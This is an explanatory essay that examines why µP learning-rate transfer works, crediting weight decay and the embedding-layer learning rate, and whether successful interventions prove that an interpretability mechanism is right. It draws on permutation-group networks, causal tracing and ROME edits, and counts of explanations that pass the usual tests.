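Maximal Update Parameterization, or µP, is a set of rules that Greg Yang and Edward Hu published in 2021. Engineers tune a "base" learning rate on a narrow network, then use µP to convert it into a rate for a wide one, a process they call learning-rate transfer. In *Weight Decay May Matter More Than µP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) list several open language models whose developers used variants of µP, and note that OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites a key paper on it.

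The advice often works. *An Empirical Study of µP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) reports that the best learning rate of those tried on a model with about 2 million parameters was also the best on one with about 10 billion, although the best rate drifted slightly when more closely spaced rates were tried. But the assumption behind the advice fails for most of a long training run.

### Where the rule comes from

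A layer multiplies its inputs X by a matrix of weights W to give outputs Y. Each training step changes the weights by ΔW, which changes the outputs by ΔY. The aim of µP is for a given base rate to change the outputs by the same proportion at any width. Kosson and colleagues write that proportion as

|ΔY| / |Y| = alignment ratio × |ΔW| / |W|

where the bars mean overall size. Weights are aligned with an input when the two, as lists of n numbers, point in similar directions. Here n is the width. The alignment ratio is the alignment of the change ΔW divided by the alignment of the weights W. The rule then follows in five steps:

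1. The initial weights are random, so their alignment with the inputs is only about 1/√n.
2. Training computes ΔW from the inputs, so ΔW should point in much the same direction as they do, whatever the width.
3. The alignment ratio therefore grows as √n. In a network m times as wide, the weights should change by a proportion √m times smaller.
4. Adam, the usual method for updating the weights of language models, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η. But each initial weight is about 1/√n, so it is √m times smaller in the wider network, and the same η would change it by a proportion √m times larger.
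5. The learning rate has to make up for both effects, so it falls to η/m.

Increasing the width from 128 to 2,048 makes m equal to 16. The alignment ratio should rise by a factor of four, from about 11 to about 45, so the relative change in the weights should be a quarter as large. The weights also start a quarter as large, so their absolute change should be a sixteenth as large. A base learning rate of 0.008 therefore becomes 0.008/16, or 0.0005.

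### The ratio falls to one

Kosson and colleagues trained LLaMA-style language models at widths from 128 to 2,048, for 20,000 steps and about 21 billion tokens. The alignment ratio depended on width at the start, as µP assumes, but soon fell to about 1 at every width. Halfway through training, it was close to 1 in every layer, even in the widest network, where it should have been at least 45 under µP's assumption.

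They attribute this largely to batch size. The theory behind µP assumes a network much wider than the number of examples in a batch, but each batch in these runs contained about a million tokens. Every token contributes to ΔW. A token's own contribution is fully aligned with its input, while the contribution from each other token is weaker by a factor of √n, where n is the width. If the B tokens in a batch are unrelated, their contributions add up at random, so the interference is about √(B/n) times as large as the token's own contribution. For a million tokens and a width of 2,048, that is about 23 times. ΔW is then hardly better aligned with the inputs than random weights are. Early in training, different tokens tend to push the weights in the same direction, so the assumption holds briefly.

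Once the ratio is 1 at every width, the outputs of the wide and narrow networks change at the same rate only if their weights do too. It is then a mistake to make the wide network's weights change by a quarter of the proportion that the narrow network's do, as µP prescribes.

### How weight decay cancels the mistake

Engineers usually combine Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step by multiplying it by 1 − ηλ. The constant λ sets the strength of the decay. The updates make the weights larger and the decay makes them smaller, until the two effects balance. If each update is at right angles to the existing weights, it adds |ΔW|² to |W|², while the decay removes about 2ηλ|W|². Setting these equal gives

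|ΔW| / |W| = √(2ηλ)

After a while, the proportional change therefore depends only on the product ηλ. There are two common ways to handle λ when µP divides η by m:

- Standard weight decay, the default in the software library PyTorch, leaves λ alone. For m = 16, the product falls to a sixteenth and the proportional change to a quarter, as µP prescribes.
- Independent weight decay multiplies λ by m. The product stays the same, so the weights of the wide network eventually change by the same proportion as those of the narrow one.

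Several teams had already found that µP transferred learning rates well only with independent decay. Kosson and colleagues found the same, and explained it: independent decay cancels µP's scaling later in training. They tried rates that differed by factors of two:

| Set-up | Best base rate, width 128 | Best base rate, width 2,048 | Actual rate at width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| µP, independent decay | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.0005 |
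| µP, standard decay | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.004 |
| µP, no decay | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.004 |
| No µP, usual warm-up | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| No µP, extra warm-up | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

With standard decay, the best actual learning rate only halved, from 0.008 to 0.004, when the network became 16 times as wide. An engineer who followed µP would have divided 0.008 by 16 and trained the wide network at an eighth of its best rate.

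With independent decay, the advice is sound because it relies on the false assumption only early in training, when the assumption is roughly true. Dividing η by m makes the first changes to the weights smaller, at a stage when the alignment ratio still depends on width. By the time the ratio has fallen, their proportional change depends on ηλ, which the rule does not alter.

### µP as a warm-up

Engineers already start most runs with a warm-up. On this account, µP with independent decay adds a second warm-up. In a simplified model with a constant learning rate, it multiplies the proportional change in the weights after t steps by

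1 / √(1 + (m² − 1) × (1 − ηλ)^(2t))

For m = 16 and ηλ = 0.0004, this factor starts at 1/16, reaches 1/2 after about 5,600 steps, and approaches 1. In real networks, the effect wears off sooner than the formula predicts.

If this is what µP does, an explicit warm-up should replace it. Kosson and colleagues trained networks without µP and multiplied the usual learning-rate schedule by an extra factor that began at 1/m and rose exponentially to 1. The best rate was then 0.008 at all three widths they tried. Lengthening the ordinary warm-up to half the run didn't work nearly as well. The extra factor needed tuning, however, and high learning rates were less stable with it than with µP.

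The final losses were very similar. At width 2,048, the best run with µP and independent decay reached 2.792, the two versions of extra warm-up reached 2.800 and 2.808, and the usual warm-up without µP reached 2.785. In these experiments, µP made the right learning rate easier to find but did not produce a better model.

In another experiment, Kosson and colleagues used an optimiser that keeps the size of the weights fixed, so the learning rate directly sets the proportional change in the weights. In runs of 100 steps, the best rate fell with width, much as µP predicts. In runs of 1,000 and 20,000 steps, it hardly changed with width. This is strong evidence for their account, because the original theory does not explain why the scaling would disappear in longer runs.

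### A proof where the assumptions hold

Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under µP*, proved that transfer works in a much simpler setting. His networks are linear, meaning each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights. They are trained to minimize squared error on a fixed dataset by plain gradient descent, which changes the weights in proportion to the gradient.

The idea is easiest to see with one training example, which has an input x of d numbers and a target y. Under µP, the output of a very wide network starts close to zero. After one step, it is approximately

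η × L × K × y,  with K = |x|² / d

where L is the number of layers that training changes. The best learning rate makes this equal to y, so η = 1/(LK), which doesn't depend on width. In a network of finite width n, the best rate differs from this by an amount of order 1/√n. Under the standard scheme, the best rate shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider. Hayou also proved that transfer holds under µP after any fixed number of steps.

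In the proof, the width goes to infinity while the number of training steps stays fixed. Language models are closer to the opposite case, since they train for many more steps than a layer has units. The proof therefore shows that µP is right in the limit it was designed for, but doesn't explain why it works for language models.

Engineers need the best learning rate to converge eventually, but they also need the remaining error in the rate to add little to the loss. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) calls transfer fast if the extra loss from reusing the narrow network's rate becomes negligible compared with the effect of width itself on the loss. This definition compares only networks trained for the same number of steps.

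### The embedding layer

Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had already questioned µP's assumptions in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*. They trained tens of thousands of language models with up to 26.8 billion parameters and measured alignment on a scale where 0.5 means none and 1 means full. In the hidden layers, alignment never exceeded 0.8, and it varied during training. These figures aren't directly comparable with the ratio that Kosson and colleagues measured, because they describe the weights as a whole rather than the latest change to them.

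Everett and colleagues also found that µP is not the only scheme that transfers learning rates. Earlier comparisons gave µP a separate learning-rate rule for each type of layer but restricted the standard scheme to one rate for all layers. When both had separate rules and well-tuned constants, the standard scheme outperformed µP. Its second-largest model did better than the largest µP model, though it had 57 per cent as many parameters.

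Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, set out to find which part of µP matters. They compared it with a standard scheme in which every layer's learning rate falls as 1/n. The two then differ in four ways:

| Setting | Standard scheme | µP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the embedding layer | falls as 1/n | constant |
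| Learning rate of the normalisation layers, which rescale activity | falls as 1/n | constant |
| Variance of the last layer's initial weights | falls as 1/n | falls as 1/n² |
| Factor applied to attention scores, for heads of size d | 1/√d | 1/d |

Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations on models with up to about a billion parameters. For each, they fitted a smooth formula for loss as a function of width and learning rate. The formula's error was about three times as large for the standard scheme as for µP, because training under the standard scheme was unstable near the best learning rate. Keeping the embedding layer's learning rate constant was enough to make the standard scheme match µP. Lowering that rate in µP brought the instability back.

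The other three changes contributed little, and two could do harm. Adding µP's attention factor to the standard scheme made transfer more fragile, and adding its rule for normalisation layers made the formula's error about ten times as large. The effects of the four changes are therefore not additive.

The embedding layer looks up a list of n numbers for each token instead of adding up n inputs, so widening the network is no reason to lower this layer's learning rate. The standard scheme lowers it anyway, by a factor of 16 when the width goes from 128 to 2,048. The version of the standard scheme that succeeded for Everett and colleagues kept this rate constant. It is less clear why training one layer too slowly would make the whole network unstable, and Kalra and Barkeshli call this counterintuitive.

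### Do the two diagnoses conflict?

Kosson and colleagues credit weight decay and an implicit warm-up, while Kalra and Barkeshli credit the embedding layer. Both can be right, because each study held constant the factor that the other varied. Kosson and colleagues tuned the embedding layer's learning rate on the narrowest network and used that rate at every width, with or without µP. Kalra and Barkeshli scaled the hidden layers' learning rate as 1/n and their weight decay as n in every combination they tested, which amounts to µP's rule with independent decay.

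Together, the results suggest that neither a constant embedding-layer rate nor independent weight decay is enough on its own. In the first study, the best base rate drifted eightfold under standard decay even though the embedding layer's rate was constant. In the second, the standard scheme was unstable even with independent weight decay. The comparison is only approximate because the studies used different data and learning-rate schedules.

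The second study may also partly explain why explicit warm-up did slightly worse than µP in the first. Kosson and colleagues applied their extra warm-up to every layer, including the embedding layer, which µP doesn't slow down. Kalra and Barkeshli found that slowing the embedding layer does the most damage early in training.

The two teams disagree about how much weight decay matters. Kalra and Barkeshli found that some schemes transfer reliably without any. In runs of a fixed length, more decay often made the loss easier to predict, but it also raised the loss at large widths. Kosson and colleagues can explain part of this. Without decay, the weights keep growing until their size and the size of each update are both proportional to η. The relative change in the weights then no longer depends on η, so it ends up similar at every width. But in their runs without decay, the best base learning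 rate still drifted fourfold.

### Who would have been misled

Engineers who used µP with standard decay for long runs were most at risk. They were unlikely to notice the problem, because the loss usually rises sharply when the learning rate is too high but only gradually when it is too low. A wide network trained at an eighth of the best rate would probably have seemed slightly disappointing rather than failed outright.

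Believing the original explanation did no harm to engineers who used independent decay or trained only for very short runs. The corrected mechanism mainly gives them a reason not to switch to standard decay and the option of using extra warm-up instead of µP.

The corrected advice is also limited because Kosson and colleagues trained every width for the same number of steps, whereas developers usually train larger models on more data. When Kalra and Barkeshli used 20 tokens per parameter, the number of steps grew as the square of the width n, and the best learning rate transferred less reliably across widths as they increased the weight decay. Letting the product ηλ fall as 1/n² reduced the drift in the best rate but didn't solve the problem. Developers who train wider models for longer therefore don't yet have a well-tested rule for weight decay.

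Transfer can also fail for a reason unrelated to alignment. As a network grows, its error on new data may fall, rise around the size at which it can first fit its training data exactly, and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Kalra and Barkeshli, in *Learning Rates Do Not Transfer Across Double Descent* (2026), found that the best learning rate for performance on new data changes sharply around that size, though it is fairly steady on either side. An engineer who tunes the learning rate on a network too small to fit its data exactly may therefore get the wrong rate for one that is large enough. Weight decay and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, each make transfer more reliable. The derivation of µP doesn't take into account whether a network can fit its data exactly, so it doesn't predict this failure.

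### What each view would have advised

An engineer who relied on the track record would have chosen the right kind of weight decay. Several teams had reported that independent decay worked better before anyone knew why, so it was enough to keep separate records for the two kinds. Those records were less useful for runs that get longer as networks get wider.

The rule of keeping only the working parts would have been too cautious. Without the assumption about alignment, only the aim of changing the outputs at the same rate at every width remains. The measurements support that aim, but the factor of 1/m no longer follows from it. An engineer who followed the rule would have given up a useful factor until someone realised that it worked as a warm-up.

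In Lakatos's terms, independent decay was at first only a patch for a failure. Kosson and colleagues made it progressive, because their explanation implied two new predictions, that extra warm-up could replace µP and that short and long runs would need different scaling. Both largely held up. This is a good reason to study proportional changes in weights further, but it isn't enough for an engineer to choose settings for the next model.

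Someone who trusts predictions only where the error makes no difference would have worked out the consequences of both possible ratios, √n and 1. Independent decay keeps the long-run change in the weights the same at every width, which is right if the ratio is 1, whereas standard decay makes it four times too small in the wide network. Engineers could have found out which ratio applied by measuring it at two small widths before training anything large. But this wouldn't have led them to the embedding layer, which they had no reason to suspect.

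### How to settle the diagnosis

Researchers could test both diagnoses in one experiment. Using the same model and data throughout, they would combine a constant or falling embedding rate with standard, independent or no weight decay, and with the usual or extra warm-up. The extra warm-up should apply only to the layers that µP slows down. They should repeat each of the 12 combinations with several random seeds, since Kalra and Barkeshli used only one. They should also include runs that get longer as the network gets wider. If both diagnoses are right, the drift in the best rate should depend mainly on weight decay and warm-up, and the instability mainly on the embedding layer.

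This would show which settings matter, but not whether alignment is the reason. To test that, researchers could vary the batch size, since smaller batches should change how well the updates align with the inputs. For each batch size, they would measure the alignment ratio at two small widths and use it to predict how the best learning rate changes with width. If the predictions were wrong, that would be evidence against the alignment explanation, even if independent decay remained good advice.

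## Does a successful intervention show that the mechanism is right?

Like Snow's evidence from the Water Lanes in York, much of the evidence in mechanistic interpretability comes from interventions. Researchers predict what will happen if they change one part of a proposed mechanism, then make the change. A successful prediction supports the mechanism only if a different mechanism would probably have given a different result.

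Three teams have explained the same kind of small network differently. The first two disagreed about what the network was doing, even though both reported successful interventions.

### A network that combines shuffles

Five cards in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement. The network receives two rearrangements and has to identify the single one that matches their combined effect. Researchers train the network on some of the 14,400 (120 × 120) possible pairs and test it on the rest.

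The network has one hidden layer, typically of 128 neurons. Each neuron looks up a number for the first shuffle and a number for the second, adds them, and replaces a negative total with zero. This last step is called a ReLU. The score of each possible answer c is then

score(c) = bias(c) + Σ u(c) × max(0, l(a) + r(b))

where a and b are the two shuffles, l(a) and r(b) are the numbers that a neuron looks up, u(c) is the weight that it gives to answer c, and the sum runs over all the neurons. The network's answer is the c with the highest score. Trained networks get almost every pair right, so the dispute is only about how they do it.

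The teams largely agree about one small part. Every shuffle is either even or odd, depending on the number of swaps it takes. Combining two even shuffles or two odd ones gives an even shuffle, while combining one of each gives an odd one. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) found at least two neurons that track whether shuffles are even or odd in every network they trained.

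The sign of a shuffle is 1 if the shuffle is even and −1 if it is odd. Neuron A computes the sign of the first shuffle minus the sign of the second, and neuron B computes the sign of the second minus the sign of the first.

| First shuffle | Second shuffle | A's total | A's output | B's output | Combined shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | even |
| odd | odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | even |
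| even | odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | 0 | odd |
| odd | even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | 2 | odd |

Neuron A alone can't settle the matter, because it gives zero in three cases and the answer is odd in one of them. Together with the bias, the two neurons add

sign(c) × (1 − A − B)

to the score of each answer c. If the combined shuffle is even, this raises the score of every even answer by 1 and lowers that of every odd one by 1. If it is odd, the reverse happens. That narrows 120 answers down to 60, and the accounts differ on how the network chooses among those.

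### First account: multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. Such an assignment is called a representation. The simplest for five cards uses 5 × 5 grids of zeros and ones, and a more economical one, the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. The sign is a representation too, with 1 × 1 matrices. On this account, the network

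1. looks up the matrices of the two shuffles, ρ(a) and ρ(b);
2. multiplies them in the hidden layer, which gives ρ(ab);
3. multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes each candidate answer c, and scores c by the trace, the sum of the numbers on the diagonal.

In a 5 × 5 grid, the trace is the number of cards that end up where they started. If c is the right answer, undoing it puts all five cards back, so the trace is 5. Every wrong answer gives a smaller trace. In the standard representation the trace is always one lower, so the right answer still has the largest trace.

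The evidence looked strong. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in its scores. Its look-up tables could have used 120 independent directions but used only 17: one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix.

The interventions also went as predicted. Deleting the part of the hidden layer's activity that matched the product of the two standard matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, above the 4.79 expected from random guessing. Deleting the parts that matched only one of the two shuffles made no difference. When the researchers replaced the activity of groups of neurons with the exact matrix entries, the loss fell by 70 per cent, as one would expect if the network were multiplying matrices slightly inaccurately.

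### Second account: ruling out positions

Stander and colleagues trained the same kind of network and found no matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, except for the sign. They noticed that most neurons' look-up tables contained only a few different numbers, each shared by a whole set of shuffles. These sets were cosets, which here means sets of shuffles that have something in common, such as the 24 that move card 1 to position 5.

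One of their examples is a neuron that checks whether card 1 ends in position 5. Suppose the first shuffle moves card 1 to position k, and the second moves whatever is in position m to position 5. Card 1 then ends in position 5 only if k and m are the same. The neuron looks up these numbers:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle moves card 1 here (k) | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
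| Second shuffle moves the card from here to position 5 (m) | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If k and m are both 2, the total is 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron does not fire. If k is 2 and m is 4, the total is 2 + 2 = 4, so the neuron fires and favours answers in which card 1 is somewhere other than position 5. If k is 4 and m is 2, the total is −4, which the ReLU sets to zero, so another neuron with the signs reversed has to cover that case. Neurons for all 25 combinations of card and position are enough to identify any shuffle by elimination.

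Stander and colleagues found the coset pattern to some degree in over 99 per cent of neurons across 228 networks, some of them trained on six cards. In 126 of the 128 five-card networks, removing the neurons that lacked the pattern didn't change the accuracy.

They also argued that their account covers most of the earlier evidence. If a network scores each answer by how many cards it puts in the right position, the scores will follow the trace, because the trace is the same count. The deletions also fit both accounts, because they show that the network needs certain patterns of activity, but not that it produced those patterns by multiplying matrices.

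### The same interventions on the wrong network

Stander and colleagues then designed interventions specifically to test the coset account. Swapping the look-up tables for the two shuffles should ruin the network, because each table sorts shuffles into different groups. Reversing the signs in both tables should do no harm, since a total of zero stays zero, but reversing the signs in only one should also ruin it. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help, because one neuron could then detect both positive and negative totals. Noise that raises the totals should do more damage than noise that lowers them, because raising the totals makes silent neurons fire.

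All these predictions came true. The paper describes the result for the absolute value as especially telling, because the matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the interventions on networks trained to add numbers on a clock with 53 hours, where 50 + 5 is 2. Because 53 is prime, the numbers on this clock have no cosets that could help, so the coset account can't be true of these networks. Both teams averaged over 128 runs:

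| Change | Shuffles: accuracy | Shuffles: loss | Clock: accuracy | Clock: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Exchange the two tables | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the signs in both tables | 100% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Reverse the signs in the first table | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
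| Noise averaging +1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
| Noise averaging −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

The clock networks started with a higher loss because they had less training, but every important change went in the same direction. Networks that could not use cosets therefore passed too, so the interventions were not a severe test of the coset account.

The sign neurons show why the absolute value helps. For any total s,

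max(0, s) = (s + |s|) / 2

Neurons A and B receive opposite totals, s and −s. The ReLU turns these into s/2 + |s|/2 and −s/2 + |s|/2, which add up to |s|. With the absolute value in place of the ReLU, the sum is 2|s|. Wu and colleagues found that the same cancellation happens across the larger groups of neurons, so the change roughly doubles the scores. Doubling the scores makes a network more confident, which lowers the loss if the network is nearly always right. A very small loss drops to about its square or less, which fits the fall from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Any network whose neurons balance in this way should benefit, whether or not it uses cosets.

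### Third account: the corners of a solid

Wu and colleagues also found a structure that combines the two accounts. In a four-card version, each card labels one corner of a tetrahedron, and each of the 24 shuffles is a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners. With five cards, the corners become five points in four dimensions, all the same distance apart, and the standard representation describes how each shuffle moves them.

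Each neuron in such a group handles one pair of corners. Its numbers come from the matrices of the representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. These numbers take only a few values because there are only a few corners, which explains the cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's table has this form exactly when it fits both earlier observations.

The earlier accounts didn't explain how the neurons work together. The matrix account didn't explain how ReLUs could multiply matrices. The coset account didn't specify which numbers each neuron should assign to its cosets, and many choices that fit it would give wrong answers. On the third account, the network has neurons for every pair of corners, gives each pair the same total weight, and measures all the corners along one shared direction, so that each corner has a height.

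For the standard representation, their formula then reduces to a simple rule. Take a candidate answer and find the leftover shuffle that separates it from the right answer. Apart from a constant and an overall scale, the candidate's score is

−Σ max(0, height of corner i − height of the corner that the leftover shuffle moves i to)

If the candidate is right, no corner moves and the penalty is zero. If it is wrong and the heights are all different, at least one corner moves down, which adds a penalty. With heights of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, a candidate that swaps the top two corners loses 2, and one that swaps the top and bottom corners loses 8. The rule also explains the cancellation, because the corners' upward and downward moves always add up to zero.

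The matrix account therefore looks incomplete rather than wrong in the way miasma theory was. The network does use the matrices, but the sum over pairs of corners produces the result that Chughtai and colleagues attributed to multiplication.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test than intervention, so they turned each explanation into a proof that the network is accurate. If an explanation is good, it should allow a shortcut to a guarantee that would otherwise require checking all 14,400 pairs. The method, which they took from earlier work by Jason Gross and others, has four steps:

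1. Build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Work out how far the right answer leads the next best one in the ideal network.
3. Calculate the most that the differences between the real and the ideal network could reduce that lead.
4. Count a pair as guaranteed if the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

Suppose the right answer leads by 10 in the ideal network. If the differences between the real and ideal networks could reduce that lead by at most 6, the real network must be right about that pair. If they could reduce it by 12, the proof guarantees nothing, though the real network may well be right. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because any error in it adds to the possible reduction.

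On the third account, the lead in the ideal network is the same for every pair, so one pair is enough to find it. Over 100 networks, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. The true accuracy averaged 100 per cent, while the guaranteed accuracy was 0 per cent under the coset account and 50.4 per cent under the third.

Most networks were far from that average. The guarantee was close to 100 per cent for about half of them and zero for most of the others. When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found that many of these networks didn't fit their account. In some, the direction for measuring height varied between neurons, and in others, some pairs of corners were missing. The account fitted 55 of the 100 networks, and for those the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. They looked for the misfits after seeing which proofs had failed,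 so the 91.7 per cent figure doesn't come from networks chosen in advance. The account fitted fewer of the networks trained only on the even shuffles of five cards, 78 per cent of which had one of the two defects.

A guarantee of zero is not strong evidence against the coset account, as Wu and colleagues point out. They assumed the worst in their proof wherever the account left something open, and may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Translating an informal explanation into a proof also takes judgement, and here critics of the coset account did the translating. A high guarantee is much better evidence for an explanation than a low one is against it.

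### An anomaly explained

The third account also explained a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Permutations of five cards have a second representation with 4 × 4 matrices, which multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign. Over 50 training runs, networks learned the standard representation much more often than the second. Chughtai and colleagues had expected them to learn one or the other more or less at random, and the second should perform better for the same total size of weights.

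On the third account, the number of neurons a representation needs depends on how many points the shuffles move around. The standard representation can work with five points, so it needs 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. The other needs at least ten points and therefore 100 neurons, out of a typical 128. Wu and colleagues report that ranking all the representations by the smallest number of points each can work with also ranks them by how often networks learn them. They say they worked out the account from the weights, so this was a novel prediction even though the frequencies were already known.

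The match is imperfect. Two representations with 5 × 5 matrices need 36 and 144 neurons for a complete set, but Chughtai and colleagues describe networks as learning them about equally often. Since the networks have fewer than 144 neurons, some must learn the second representation with an incomplete set.

### What survived from the earlier accounts

The first two accounts were useful despite their gaps. To predict the effects of their deletions, Chughtai and colleagues needed to assume only that the answer depends on activity belonging to a few representations. That assumption doesn't depend on the claim about multiplication, and it held in every network the third team examined, as did the coset pattern. Someone who followed the first view and kept only what the predictions needed would have kept the correct parts.

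The prediction about which representations networks prefer depended on the missing details, and it failed. Even a long record of successful deletions would not have revealed the problem, because deleting activity from a trained network doesn't test how training produced that activity.

### Editing facts in language models

Interventions on language models raised a similar problem earlier. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a way to find where a model holds a fact. They give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and add random noise to the numbers that stand for "The Space Needle". In one example, this cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0.001. They then restore the original activity at one place at a time. If the probability recovers, that place carries information about the fact.

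The same researchers used tracing to choose where to edit. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of a single layer so that the model gives a new answer. It worked very well in the layers that tracing, on average, had identified, so the two results seemed to support each other.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this fact by fact on the open 6-billion-parameter language model GPT-J. They traced 652 facts and edited each one at several layers. A score of 100 per cent meant that the model became certain of the new answer. The edits averaged 99 per cent at layer 6, the usual choice, and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. Yet tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that people normally edited.

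Tracing also failed to predict which edits would work best. Edits at layer 6 were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there, with a correlation of −0.13. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8 per cent. The researchers also tried other editing methods, and tried erasing or strengthening facts instead of replacing them. The most that tracing added to the explained variation was about 3 percentage points, in a task designed to resemble tracing.

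Hase and colleagues suggest that a fact builds up over many layers and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that the model normally stores the fact there. Tracing had still helped show which word in the prompt to target, so they don't conclude that it is worthless. Their experiments covered only short English prompts and two fairly small models, so the result may not hold for other kinds of knowledge or for today's much larger models.

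### Interventions through unused pathways

An intervention can work through parts of a network that normally do nothing. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 for interventions that change a combination of neurons together, along a direction in the model's activity.

A made-up network with three neurons shows how this can happen. The input x is either 1 or −1. Neuron 1 copies x and passes it to the output. Neuron 2 also copies x, but nothing uses it. Neuron 3 is always zero, though the output would change if it weren't:

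output = neuron 1 + 2 × neuron 3

Suppose a researcher suspects that the network stores x in the direction that combines neurons 2 and 3 equally. They run the network with x = −1, but set its activity along that direction to what it would be for x = 1. This adds 1 to both neurons, so neuron 2 goes from −1 to 0 and neuron 3 from 0 to 1. The output becomes −1 + 2 = 1, exactly as if x had been 1. The intervention succeeds even though the network doesn't normally use either neuron to produce its output, so holding both at zero would leave every output unchanged.

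A different team, led by Zhengxuan Wu, replied in 2024. Méloux, Portet and colleagues report in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that Wu's team argued, among other things, that explanations are meant to let people predict and control the model, and that those found with the team's method still do. Méloux and colleagues think the disagreement disappears once each side states what it wants from an explanation.

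That is reasonable for someone who only wants to steer the output, since the researcher in the example can do so reliably. But success at steering doesn't guarantee success at other interventions. It is less reassuring if the goal is to remove a behaviour, because deleting neurons 2 and 3 would accomplish nothing.

### How many mechanisms pass the tests?

Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual tests could ever single out one mechanism. They trained networks small enough that they could check practically every possible explanation. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

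They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give all the right answers on their own, and found 85 in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They then tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logical steps such as "and" and "or", and found about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations of the network in total.

Next they started from two candidate algorithms and tested them by intervention, replacing the activity of some neurons with the activity those neurons had for a different input. They then checked whether the output changed as the algorithm implied. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the search found 159 ways to match them to the neurons. So even perfect results on this test could not show which algorithm the network used.

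Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the typical number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logical functions at once, at least up to four. Language models learn many tasks, so they may have fewer explanations for each, but nobody has shown this. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

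These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a different explanation. Which neurons run the algorithm matters for editing the network but not for predicting its output. Researchers also have to choose what form an explanation should take. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, notes that circuits are one option and that early studies described some networks instead as machines that step between a limited number of states.

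As one remedy, Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and justify anything it leaves out. The proofs for the card networks come close to this, because every weight that differs from its value in the ideal network weakens the guarantee. Showing that a circuit gives the right answers on its own doesn't require explaining what the other neurons do.

### What would settle the dispute

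For the card networks, researchers could begin with a prediction on which the accounts differ. For any pair of shuffles, ten wrong answers differ from the right one by a single swap. All ten should have the same score if the scores come from traces, or if the network just counts cards in the right position. On the third account, the scores should vary with the heights of the two corners exchanged, which researchers can read from the weights beforehand. The differences may be small in a network that contains several groups of neurons with different heights, so researchers should also predict how large the differences will be. Chughtai and colleagues treated the 15 per cent of variation that their account didn't explain as noise, and this test would show whether some of it depends on the heights.

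Changing the number of neurons would test the explanation of the anomaly. With only 50 neurons, networks should almost never learn the representation that needs 100. The representation with 6 × 6 matrices, which needs 400 neurons and never appeared in the 50 runs, should start to appear in much wider networks. If width didn't change how often networks learn each representation, the number of neurons probably wouldn't explain the anomaly.

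Supporters of each account should also write their own proofs, so that no one can blame a weak guarantee on an unsympathetic translation of their account into a proof. They should then try to explain the 45 networks that the third account doesn't fit, and test that explanation on newly trained networks.

Nobody can check every input to a large language model, so researchers studying these models will have to rely mainly on interventions. Before each intervention, they should state what result each rival mechanism predicts. They should repeat the intervention in places where it should fail if the proposed mechanism is right, as Hase and colleagues did with edits, and on a model known to work differently, as Wu and colleagues did with the clock. They should also disable the proposed pathway and see whether the behaviour stops. If it continues, the model has another way to produce it.

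## Is mechanistic interpretability still predicting new facts?

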